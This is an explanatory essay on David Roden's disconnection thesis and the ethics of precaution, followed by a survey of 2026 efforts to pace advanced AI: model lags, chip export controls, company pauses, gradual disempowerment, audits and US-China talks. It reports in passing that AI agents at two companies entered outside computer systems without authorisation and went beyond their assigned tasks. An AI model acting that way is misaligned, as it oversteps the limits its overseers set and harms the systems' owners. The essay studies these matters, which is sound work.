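Roden defines posthumans without assuming a human essence, which he considers as doubtful as an essence of technology. He starts from a system he calls the Wide Human, which consists of people and the things that depend on this system and help keep it going, such as toothbrushes and pet pigs. People depend on the system too. For example, hardly anyone could multiply 4,738 by 291 without the numerals and the method that other people invented. The Wide Human is nearly the same as the technical system, with languages and domestic animals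 added.

A wide descendant is anything that a technical process produces from some part of the Wide Human, or from an earlier wide descendant. It could be a genetically altered child, an uploaded mind or a robot. According to the disconnection thesis, a wide descendant is posthuman if and only if technical alteration has caused it to stop belonging to the Wide Human, or it is a wide descendant of such a being.

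The wild horses of the American West descend from animals that escaped from Spanish settlers. They left the Wide Human, but they are not posthuman, because horses could live on grass long before anyone tamed them. Suppose instead that a mining company builds a robot that learns to repair itself and to make other robots from the ore it digs, and that keeps going after the company closes. This robot would be posthuman, and so would the robots it made later, although they had never belonged to the Wide Human.

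In 2013, Roden thought that no existing AI had disconnected, because people had to build, maintain and power it. Some AI agents went beyond their authorised tasks in 2026, but an agent that does this has still not disconnected if it depends on people in these ways.

### Why a discarded phone does not count

Roden stipulates that only agents can disconnect from the Wide Human. Without this condition, a phone in a landfill site might seem to have disconnected, because it no longer does anything for anybody. The condition also excludes ruins and the hulks of old ships. Roden then has to say what an agent is without assuming that every agent thinks like a human being.

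His answer is functional autonomy, the capacity of a self-maintaining system to use the world to keep itself going while becoming useful to other things. It comes in degrees, so arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy and learning to swim increases it. The phone has none, since it cannot find electricity or mend its screen. A machine whose only goal was making paper clips could have a great deal, even if it never spoke to anyone or reflected on what it was doing.

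Roden also expects posthumans to be able to acquire purposes that people did not set. This is different from being able to survive without people. A self-repairing buoy might measure the temperature of the sea for centuries after its makers had died, but it would still be serving their purpose. A prisoner has purposes of his own but relies on the guards for food. Disconnection seems to require both kinds of independence.

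So an AI system could pursue its own ends and do enormous harm without ever disconnecting. Utopia or Dystopia's *The King of Weird Futures*, a review of Roden's book, makes a related objection. Animals on an island can evolve into something new because they are isolated, but technology now develops everywhere at once. The reviewer therefore expects the most disruptive changes to come from inside the Wide Human, where the resources are. If so, a society that guarded only against disconnection would miss them.

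### Agents with ends in a system without any

Roden believes that the technical system has no purpose, but that agents with purposes of their own may arise from it. These beliefs are compatible, since people already pursue their own purposes within the system without giving it one.

Neither belief supports the other. A system without ends might never produce an independent agent, and researchers might deliberately produce one through a carefully planned programme. Roden uses the part of his theory of technology that concerns foresight and control. He thinks nobody can tell which techniques will contribute to a disconnection, because techniques multiply and move between fields.

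Someone who merged the two beliefs might imagine technology itself becoming conscious and wanting something. Vaccari attacks this idea, partly because he thinks it encourages "hopeful passivity" in everyone except a few powerful people.

### The argument against precaution

People who might create posthumans face what Roden calls the posthuman impasse. They ought to assess what they are making, and it would be irresponsible to ignore the possibility of creating posthumans, but they may be unable to assess beings so unlike themselves. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, trading programs too fast for any conscious person to follow take over the economy and grind up inhabited planets for materials. Stross can stipulate that this is dreadful, but Roden thinks that people who met real posthumans might find that judgement harder to make.

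Roden argues against the obvious policy of preventing disconnection as a precaution. The rough outline of his argument below combines the 2013 chapter with the summary of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

1. A policy of prevention needs a target, meaning the techniques to stop, and a measure, meaning some way of telling that what it prevents would be bad.
2. Nobody can tell which techniques lead to disconnection until one of them is on the point of doing so.
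3. Nobody can judge posthuman lives before there are any.
4. So a policy of prevention has neither a target nor a measure.
5. People have an interest in judging the beings they may produce, and they can do so only by making posthumans or becoming posthuman.
6. So they have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman.

The second premise relies on what philosophers call diachronic emergence, in which nobody can work out a result from the starting conditions without letting the process run. Roden compares this to the work of George Boole and Gottlob Frege on formal logic in the nineteenth century. Programming languages are built on that work, but no forecaster of the time could have predicted their effect on the world. In *Letters from the Ocean Terminus*, which mixes theory with fiction, Roden adds that a simulation good enough to predict a disconnection would be likely to produce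 one.

Forbidding every technique whose long-run effects are uncertain would rule out almost everything, including giving up existing techniques, since people depend on so many of them. A usable rule of precaution therefore has to require some evidence of danger. Roden thinks this evidence will come too late, which is an extreme form of Collingridge's dilemma.

Roden has drawn conclusions of different strengths from the argument. *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2011) claims that it implies "an affirmative ethic of radical self-alteration". The 2013 chapter concludes only that trying to create or become posthumans is compatible with a reasonable degree of precaution. The weaker conclusion is much easier to defend, because an interest in knowing something is not always a good enough reason to find out. Someone who picks an unfamiliar mushroom has an interest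 in knowing whether it is poisonous, but that is not a good enough reason to eat it.

The third premise also weakens the case for precaution less than it seems to. Farmers do not need to know what it is like to be a locust to know that a swarm would be bad for them. Roden accepts that some disconnections could quickly wipe out humanity, but replies that we cannot assume that a world of posthumans without humans would be worse than a world of humans without posthumans. Perhaps we can't, but the end of humanity would still be a loss, even if something else might outweigh it. Roden can describe that loss in terms of functional autonomy, since he says that people experience a drastic reduction in theirs as harm.

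His later work makes the fifth premise harder to accept. In 2018, he imagined a "hyperplastic" agent that can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own body. He argued that, on certain assumptions about mind and body, such an agent would have no use for ideas like belief and desire, and people could not interpret it or even recognise it as an agent. He admits that nothing close to it may be possible, but he also concedes that his theory provides no criteria for telling when a disconnection has occurred. If people might fail to recognise posthumans, creating some is not a reliable way to learn whether their lives are worth living.

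### Giving up a whole class of work

People can sometimes prevent a harm without knowing its exact cause. In 1377, Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began making travellers from plague areas wait a month outside the city. Nobody identified the plague bacterium until 1894. The rule must have delayed many healthy people, but the city could apply it without knowing which travellers were infected, or with what.

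Suppose one of twenty lines of research will lead to disconnection, and nobody knows which. If a government closes five at random, it has a 25 per cent chance of preventing the disconnection. If experts can pick five suspects with a 60 per cent probability that the dangerous line is among them, closing those five raises the chance to 60 per cent. Either way, the government also closes at least four harmless lines of research. That loss may be too great to accept, but the policy does have a target.

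Experts can get some guidance from Roden's own definition of disconnection, though he would say they have nothing to go on, because technologies with little in common could all lead to it. A disconnected being has to keep itself going without people, and posthumans that lasted would presumably have to reproduce. A government could therefore restrict machines that supply their own energy, repair themselves and copy themselves, whatever technology they used. It would not have to ban Boole's logic, just as a government can ban bomb-making without banning chemistry lessons. Roden thinks that beings with less than human capacities are unlikely to disconnect, so he does not believe that every line of research is equally suspect.

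Such a rule could still fail. A machine might acquire the forbidden abilities gradually, or several harmless machines might have them only in combination. Rival governments would also have to trust one another to keep the rule, and they might disagree about whether a self-repairing factory had broken it.

### Waiting while the choice is open

A society deciding whether to create posthumans this century seems to have a reason to wait, because it can still choose to create them in the next century but may not be able to go back once it has.

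The strength of the reason to wait depends on what people can learn in the meantime. Suppose that creating posthumans is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, so that creating them now is worth 0 on average. If people could first discover which value was correct, they would go ahead only in the good case, and the average would rise to 5, minus any loss from the delay. If waiting taught them nothing, they would face the same gamble later. Roden would object to the numbers, because he denies that human and posthuman lives can necessarily be measured on the same scale, but the example shows why his third premise matters. If people can learn about posthumans only by making them, much of the case for waiting disappears.

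However, he says that disconnection might come by degrees, and slowly compared with a human lifetime. Some beings might think both in words and in the new way, and could explain each side to the other. People could then learn from partial disconnections and stop if they disliked what they saw. They would learn much less from a sudden disconnection, which would also be the hardest kind to undo.

Roden warns in a footnote that giving up technology might be as disastrous as anything it could lead to. This is a strong point about antibiotics or the electricity supply, which billions of people already rely on, but a weaker one about machines that do not exist yet. Those who would welcome posthumans also have a reason to be careful. Utopia or Dystopia observes that a catastrophe that ended human history would probably prevent a posthuman history as well.

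### Who may decide

The same review raises the question of how Roden's openness to strange futures fits with efforts to put technology under democratic control. A disconnection would affect everyone alive, so they all have a strong claim to a say in whether it happens.

Roden argues that no state could settle this question in the ordinary way. A vote needs a list of voters, and creating posthumans might change who should be on it. If only present-day humans decide, they settle in advance whose judgement counts, which is part of the dispute.

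The difficulty is real, but other decisions raise it too. Governments decide where to bury nuclear waste that will outlast every living voter, and few people think today's voters should have no say just because their descendants cannot vote. Roden's argument applies to creating posthumans as much as to preventing them. If nobody has the authority to forbid posthumans on behalf of everyone, a laboratory hardly has the authority to make them for everyone, and a later generation would find it much harder to undo their creation than to lift a ban.

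### Honouring the wrong note

Roden proposes that people discover values by taking part and experimenting, and cannot settle them all beforehand. His 2019 essay on improvisation illustrates this with a story the pianist Herbie Hancock told about playing with Miles Davis. Hancock was certain he had played a wrong note until Davis responded in a way that made it feel right. According to Roden, neither musician was applying a rule that had permitted the note all along. If Hancock had known such a rule, the note would not have sounded wrong to him.

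Roden compares agents who cling to fixed ends in a changing technical system to a statistical model that fits its old data too closely and fails when conditions change. Like the musicians, these agents need to be able to acquire new ends, and he values technologies that help them do so. He claims only that these technologies would preserve people as agents, "though not, perhaps, as human", and not that they would make anyone happier.

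The story describes well how people come to value things they did not expect to like. But a wrong note lasts a moment, and if Davis had found no answer to it, the band could have played another tune. The musicians had also agreed to improvise, and they had years of practice and a shared tradition to help them recover. An experiment that might end human life has none of these advantages. The comparison supports experimenting where people can survive their mistakes, which someone who favoured precaution might also recommend.

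### Agents and moral agents

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks Roden should have said more about the difference between agency and moral agency. A fox is an agent but isn't morally responsible for killing hens, and posthumans could likewise act for themselves without being responsible for what they did. On the reviewer's reading, Roden treats morality as a matter of reflecting and deliberating, so posthumans who did this better than people might also be more moral. The reviewer objects that this leaves out motivation and emotion. A swindler, for example, may deliberate well about how to rob a widow while feeling nothing for her.

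Roden's later article partly answers the complaint by distinguishing functional autonomy from personhood, which involves answering to reasons and belonging to a moral community. He says that posthumans might be functionally autonomous without being persons. But this makes it harder to see why people should take risks to bring posthumans about. In a passage the reviewer quotes from the book, Roden says disconnection may be "an opportunity to explore morally considerable states of being". Disconnection can offer that opportunity only if some posthumans have lives that matter morally, and a machine's ability to fuel and repair itself is no evidence that it has such a life.

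## Steering advanced AI

No existing AI system can fuel and repair itself, but companies and governments are already arguing about how fast to let AI develop. People who argue that nobody controls technology claim that techniques spread beyond anyone's reach and that those who hold back lose to competitors who don't. Both claims are easier to check for AI than for technology as a whole, because researchers measure the gap between competitors and several companies tried to hold back in 2026.

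### How soon rivals catch up

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has a copy that the developer cannot take back. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the company keeps the trained parameters on its own computers and customers use the model over the internet. The time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one therefore roughly measures how long a company can keep an ability to itself.

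Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute, measured this lag in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), using an index that combines results from many tests. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed models on average, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points, so the gap does not seem to be closing.

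The figure is imprecise. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, but its plausible scores range from about 148 to 159, which is wider than the gap. The lag also varies by ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about furniture assembly on which open-weight models were about seven months behind.

Catching up seems to take much less computing than leading. Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations went into training some of the models.

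| Model | Developer | Released | Operations in training | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Less than six months after GPT-5, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of it using about an eleventh of the computing. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but those figures would have to be badly wrong to reverse the comparison.

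General progress in methods explains only part of the saving. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement would fall by about 40 per cent in six months, but Moonshot used about 91 per cent less computing than OpenAI. Later developers also know that the goal is possible and roughly how others reached it. Some use distillation, training a model on another model's answers, and the figures leave out the computing used to build the model that supplied those answers.

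### Chips, memory and power

The hardware moves much less easily. Training and running a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Two South Korean firms and one American firm make almost all of the fast memory the chips need. A large data centre can draw a gigawatt of power, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces.

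The United States has used this scarcity against China. In October 2022, it restricted exports of its best AI chips and the equipment for making them, and in December 2024 it extended the restrictions to advanced memory. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to Chinese buyers.

These controls have had some effect. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that China was still several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Amodei supports the controls, so he is not neutral, but Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer targeted by the controls, has also described their effect. He said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

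The controls have also let chips through. Nvidia designed slower chips that fell just within the limits, and smugglers sent faster ones via other countries. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than any China could legally buy at the time.

The lag in models has been only a few months, despite a lag of several years in chips. The controls may still have worked, since the lag in models might have been even shorter without them. They probably limit the use of AI more than the knowledge of how to build it. A company with a tenth of its rival's chips may be able to train an equally good model a little later, but it can run only about a tenth as many copies. That matters if governments and companies come to rely on millions of copies to do research or run factories.

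### A year of pledges and pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

In July, more than 1,100 people signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Most worked at the leading AI companies, and they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to The AI Daily Brief, the signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked governments to help develop ways to set the pace of AI development deliberately.

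Vaccari's suspicion of people who say that nobody is in charge applies here, since some of the signatories decide what their companies build. Within weeks, however, companies did slow down. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic suspended some of its own work. Several of the pauses were responses to incidents during the year in which AI agents at both companies entered outside computer systems without authorisation.

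In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the lull to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but added that the AI companies, unlike the drivers, had no formal agreement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, similarly told Fortune (2026) that he wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify. He thought the companies had not yet used the extra time for serious preventative controls.

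In September, Amodei argued for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI was speeding up its own development, and that systems that behaved as badly as the present ones but were more capable could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first of these steps. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

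Critics said a slowdown could strengthen the largest laboratories just as others were trying to catch up, and that this might even be a motive for it (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). The effect would depend on the rules. If only the leaders slowed down, smaller rivals would gain, but a licence that cost every company fifty million dollars would favour the rich ones.

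The American government sent mixed signals about AI. On 25 September, it announced a dialogue with China about the technology's risks and benefits. The next day, Trump said the country would not slow down, and he soon promised never to stifle AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors.

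OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety test results, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The interruption lasted only weeks. By late November, OpenAI had released a successor, Astra 6.2, according to *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter.

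On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building it, until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that he called the delay a precaution that no incident had prompted. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more and reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to working on security and safeguards. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admitted that they would make up for some of the delay. Anthropic had sold shares to the public eleven days earlier, so its new shareholders bore part of the delay's cost.

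Anthropic will also wait fourteen days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on the abilities of later models. If a company trained such a model every 120 days and the wait delayed the next one by the full fourteen days, each cycle would take 134 days and the pace would fall by about a tenth. Amodei calls the wait a small first step, which seems fair.

### What a pause can achieve

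How much one company's pause delays the whole field depends on how close its rivals are and whether they need its help. Suppose a leader is four months ahead of its only rival and pauses for six months. If we measure a model's level in months of progress at normal speed, the leader starts at 4 and the rival at 0.

| Months since the pause began | Leader without a pause | Leader with a pause | Independent rival | Rival at half speed |
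|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 3 |

An independent rival catches up with the leader after four months and then passes it. After six months the best model is at level 6, which the leader would have reached in month 2 without the pause. The pause has delayed the frontier by four months, and a year-long pause would not have delayed it any further.

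The result changes if the rival relies on the leader's discoveries and slows to half speed without them. The rival then needs eight months to reach level 4, so the leader is still ahead when it resumes, and the pause delays the frontier by the full six months. But the leader's advantage shrinks from four months of progress to one.

Copying therefore has two opposite effects on control. It lets a follower catch up cheaply, but if the leader stops, a follower that learns mainly from the leader's answers cannot overtake it by copying, although a company with its own researchers and ideas can still do so.

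The leading companies appear to be independent rivals with almost no lead over one another. Between 19 February and 16 April 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model that scored between 156.1 and 156.7 on Epoch AI's index. If a company with a two-week lead pauses for six weeks, it delays the frontier by two weeks. This makes sense of the condition that Anthropic adopted in February, because a company with no lead that pauses gives up its position without delaying the frontier. But if all the companies reason this way, none will pause, even if they would all prefer a slower race, an outcome Elster called suboptimality.

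If all the closed developers paused together, the nearest followers would be the developers of open-weight models, who are about four months behind. A joint pause could delay the frontier by at least four months, and longer if the followers depend on distillation. But companies that agree with each other to produce less may be breaking competition law, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support. A report that Fudan University has summarised similarly concludes that one laboratory stopping alone would achieve much less than several in different countries stopping under the same verified conditions.

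A company can pause to delay the frontier and to make its own model safer, and others may copy what it learns. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

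Mowshowitz likes the method but doubts the result. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he objects that to lead the race to the top, Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which encourages others to run both races. The objection is hard to dismiss because Amodei himself says that being ahead speeds up the field.

### Losing influence without a takeover

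People could also lose influence over AI without any single decision to give it up. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and his colleagues describe how this could happen. They observe that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they depended on people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.

People could lose influence over the economy and government even if no AI system seeks power. If AI can do the same work more cheaply, a firm that keeps its human staff will lose customers to one that doesn't. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has to care whether people have jobs. If the money came from a few hundred data centres instead, it could neglect its citizens with less risk, as some governments with large oil revenues do. These losses reinforce one another, because companies that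 grow rich from AI can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.

In this theory, as in Roden's, the overall result comes from many separate decisions, and nobody intends it. But Kulveit and his colleagues hope that society's main systems will remain "meaningfully guided by human values and preferences", and Roden would ask whether anybody had been guiding them. The two views are easier to reconcile if we distinguish influence from control. Workers who can strike have never controlled the economy, but employers have had to take account of them. Losing that influence could be a disaster even for people who never had control.

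In reply, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind, including those of Kulveit and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt, because millions of people who had lost their jobs would still have votes for some time, and could use them to tax data centres or close them. Companies also need customers who can pay. But interruptions would help only if they came while people still had enough influence to use them.

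*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the theory as a chain of events in which AI spreads, displaces workers and leaves them unable to afford basic necessities. Its remedies include managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. A guaranteed income would break that chain but would not address Kulveit's main worry, because people who live on an allowance cannot threaten to stop work, and whoever pays the allowance can reduce it.

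A more hopeful reply is that if AI systems do what their owners ask, people can use them to notice the danger and defend their interests. A tenant with an excellent AI lawyer may be in a stronger position than any tenant today, but the landlord will have one too, probably a better one. The reply is also weaker if competition rewards people for letting their systems make more and more decisions without asking them.

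Some people in the industry may not regard a transfer of power to AI as a loss. Lotz cites a report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei has disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

### Controlling the chips

Of the four main proposals for steering AI, controls on chips depend most on the limits of mobility. They rely on advanced hardware staying scarce and on the few governments with authority over its makers acting together. Both conditions are reasonable to assume for now, but the controls themselves give China a strong reason to build its own supply.

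In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), Nicholas Caputo identifies another weakness in many rules for advanced AI, which treat the scale of pre-training as the bottleneck that governments can watch. Developers have found that a model often gives better answers if it works through a problem at length before replying, which uses more computing after training. A rule that counts only the computing used in training will miss this. Controls on chips are less affected, because the extra computing needs chips too.

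In the pause example, chip controls could slow an independent rival to half speed. Amodei takes roughly this approach. He wants American companies to slow down while the government keeps advanced chips from China. According to Mowshowitz, he supports three bills to tighten the restrictions, including the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check where exported chips are. But a leader can also use a larger lead to stay ahead instead of slowing down.

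### Putting protection first

Nick Bostrom's advice to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones is known as differential technology development. Suppose that in twelve months AI systems will be able to break into most hospital computers, and that hospitals need eighteen months to repair the flaws. The hospitals would be exposed for six months. A government could close the gap by delaying the AI, paying for faster repairs, or doing some of each.

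This approach needs less authority than the others, because a government can pay for repairs without anyone's permission. The spread of techniques between laboratories can even help. If one laboratory publishes a better way of detecting faults in AI models, every other laboratory can use it, so it matters less who invents a protection that is easy to copy.

It is hard to tell the two kinds of technology apart. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues trained AI systems by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. They wanted AI to follow human wishes that are hard to write down as rules. OpenAI later used the method to make language models follow instructions, which helped turn them into a mass product and so start the present race. The technique served its original purpose, but it also did much to speed up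 what its inventors were worried about.

Roden's argument predicts that some cases will turn out this way, but not that all will. Better security for a hospital's records is much less likely to speed up AI than a better training method. The safest candidates are therefore protections that work outside the AI system, such as patched software, stocks of protective masks, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. They would be useful even if forecasts about AI were wrong.

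### Audits with legal force

Auditors need to examine a model before its parameters are published. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a closed model, and the company can switch it off the same day. If the company has published the parameters, the order will stop further downloads from its website but will not remove the copies people already have.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test models itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission has authority over companies in California or Beijing only if they sell in Europe, but most of them want to. In Illinois, Senate Bill 315 also requires outside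 audits.

European law places its strictest duties on models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses one. GPT-4 is above this threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 is below it, although it scored 22 points higher than GPT-4. A threshold that looked strict in 2023 now misses some much more capable models, though the Commission can add a model to the list on other grounds. This is a small example of what Roden says about foresight, and of how people can manage without foresight by correcting the rule.

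OpenAI has proposed a different measure. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. To pass a threshold, a developer would have to show adequate safeguards.

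Perplexity is harder to game than a promise, as long as every company tests its models on the same text and none of the models have seen it before. But a model can solve harder problems by reasoning for longer, without predicting text any better, so perplexity has the same weakness that Caputo found in rules based on training. OpenAI accepts that regulators would need other tests as well.

Amodei wants American law to require risk assessments, outside tests, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. A regulator could block a dangerous release, and a company would have to assess a model before training it and before using it internally. If the rules began only when a product went on sale, a company could use an unsafe model for its own research for months.

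Mowshowitz supports most of this but doubts that the audits would be effective. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept another for its real decisions, so a less careful company could easily write a meaningless report. He also thinks companies have not given the embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Bank supervisors face the same conflict but have legal powers to overcome it, which evaluators who are there by invitation lack.

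### Agreement between governments

The other proposals use authority that already exists, whereas an international agreement would have to create it. If the agreement included every country able to build advanced AI, nobody could gain by moving to a place with weaker rules, and the leader's pause would no longer help a foreign rival. The parties would need a way to detect cheating. Large data centres are hard to hide, so the scarce hardware is useful to inspectors as well as exporters. It would be much harder to find people improving a model they had already copied.

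The United States and China are a long way from this. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that they would talk again by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for discussing incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which describe the dialogue as an exchange of views and commit neither side to any limits. The governments also used different names for the subject, with the Americans writing "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese "AI".

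Ahead of another meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping due in November, the investor Stephen Wu said the real questions about a US-China hotline were what would count as an incident and who would answer. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A hotline could still prevent a war if one country's AI agents broke into the other's power grid and the first country's government needed to explain that it had not ordered an attack.

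Governments can act at home without waiting for a treaty. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability appears in a jurisdiction, and suggests that American regulation may be a good place to start. AI Futures Project thinks Washington could already require American companies to slow down with little preparation. One reader replied that no law allows this. Even if that is right, Congress could pass one, and it would cover much of the frontier because several of the leading developers are American. The length of the delay would then depend on how far behind the Chinese developers were and how much they had been relying on American models.
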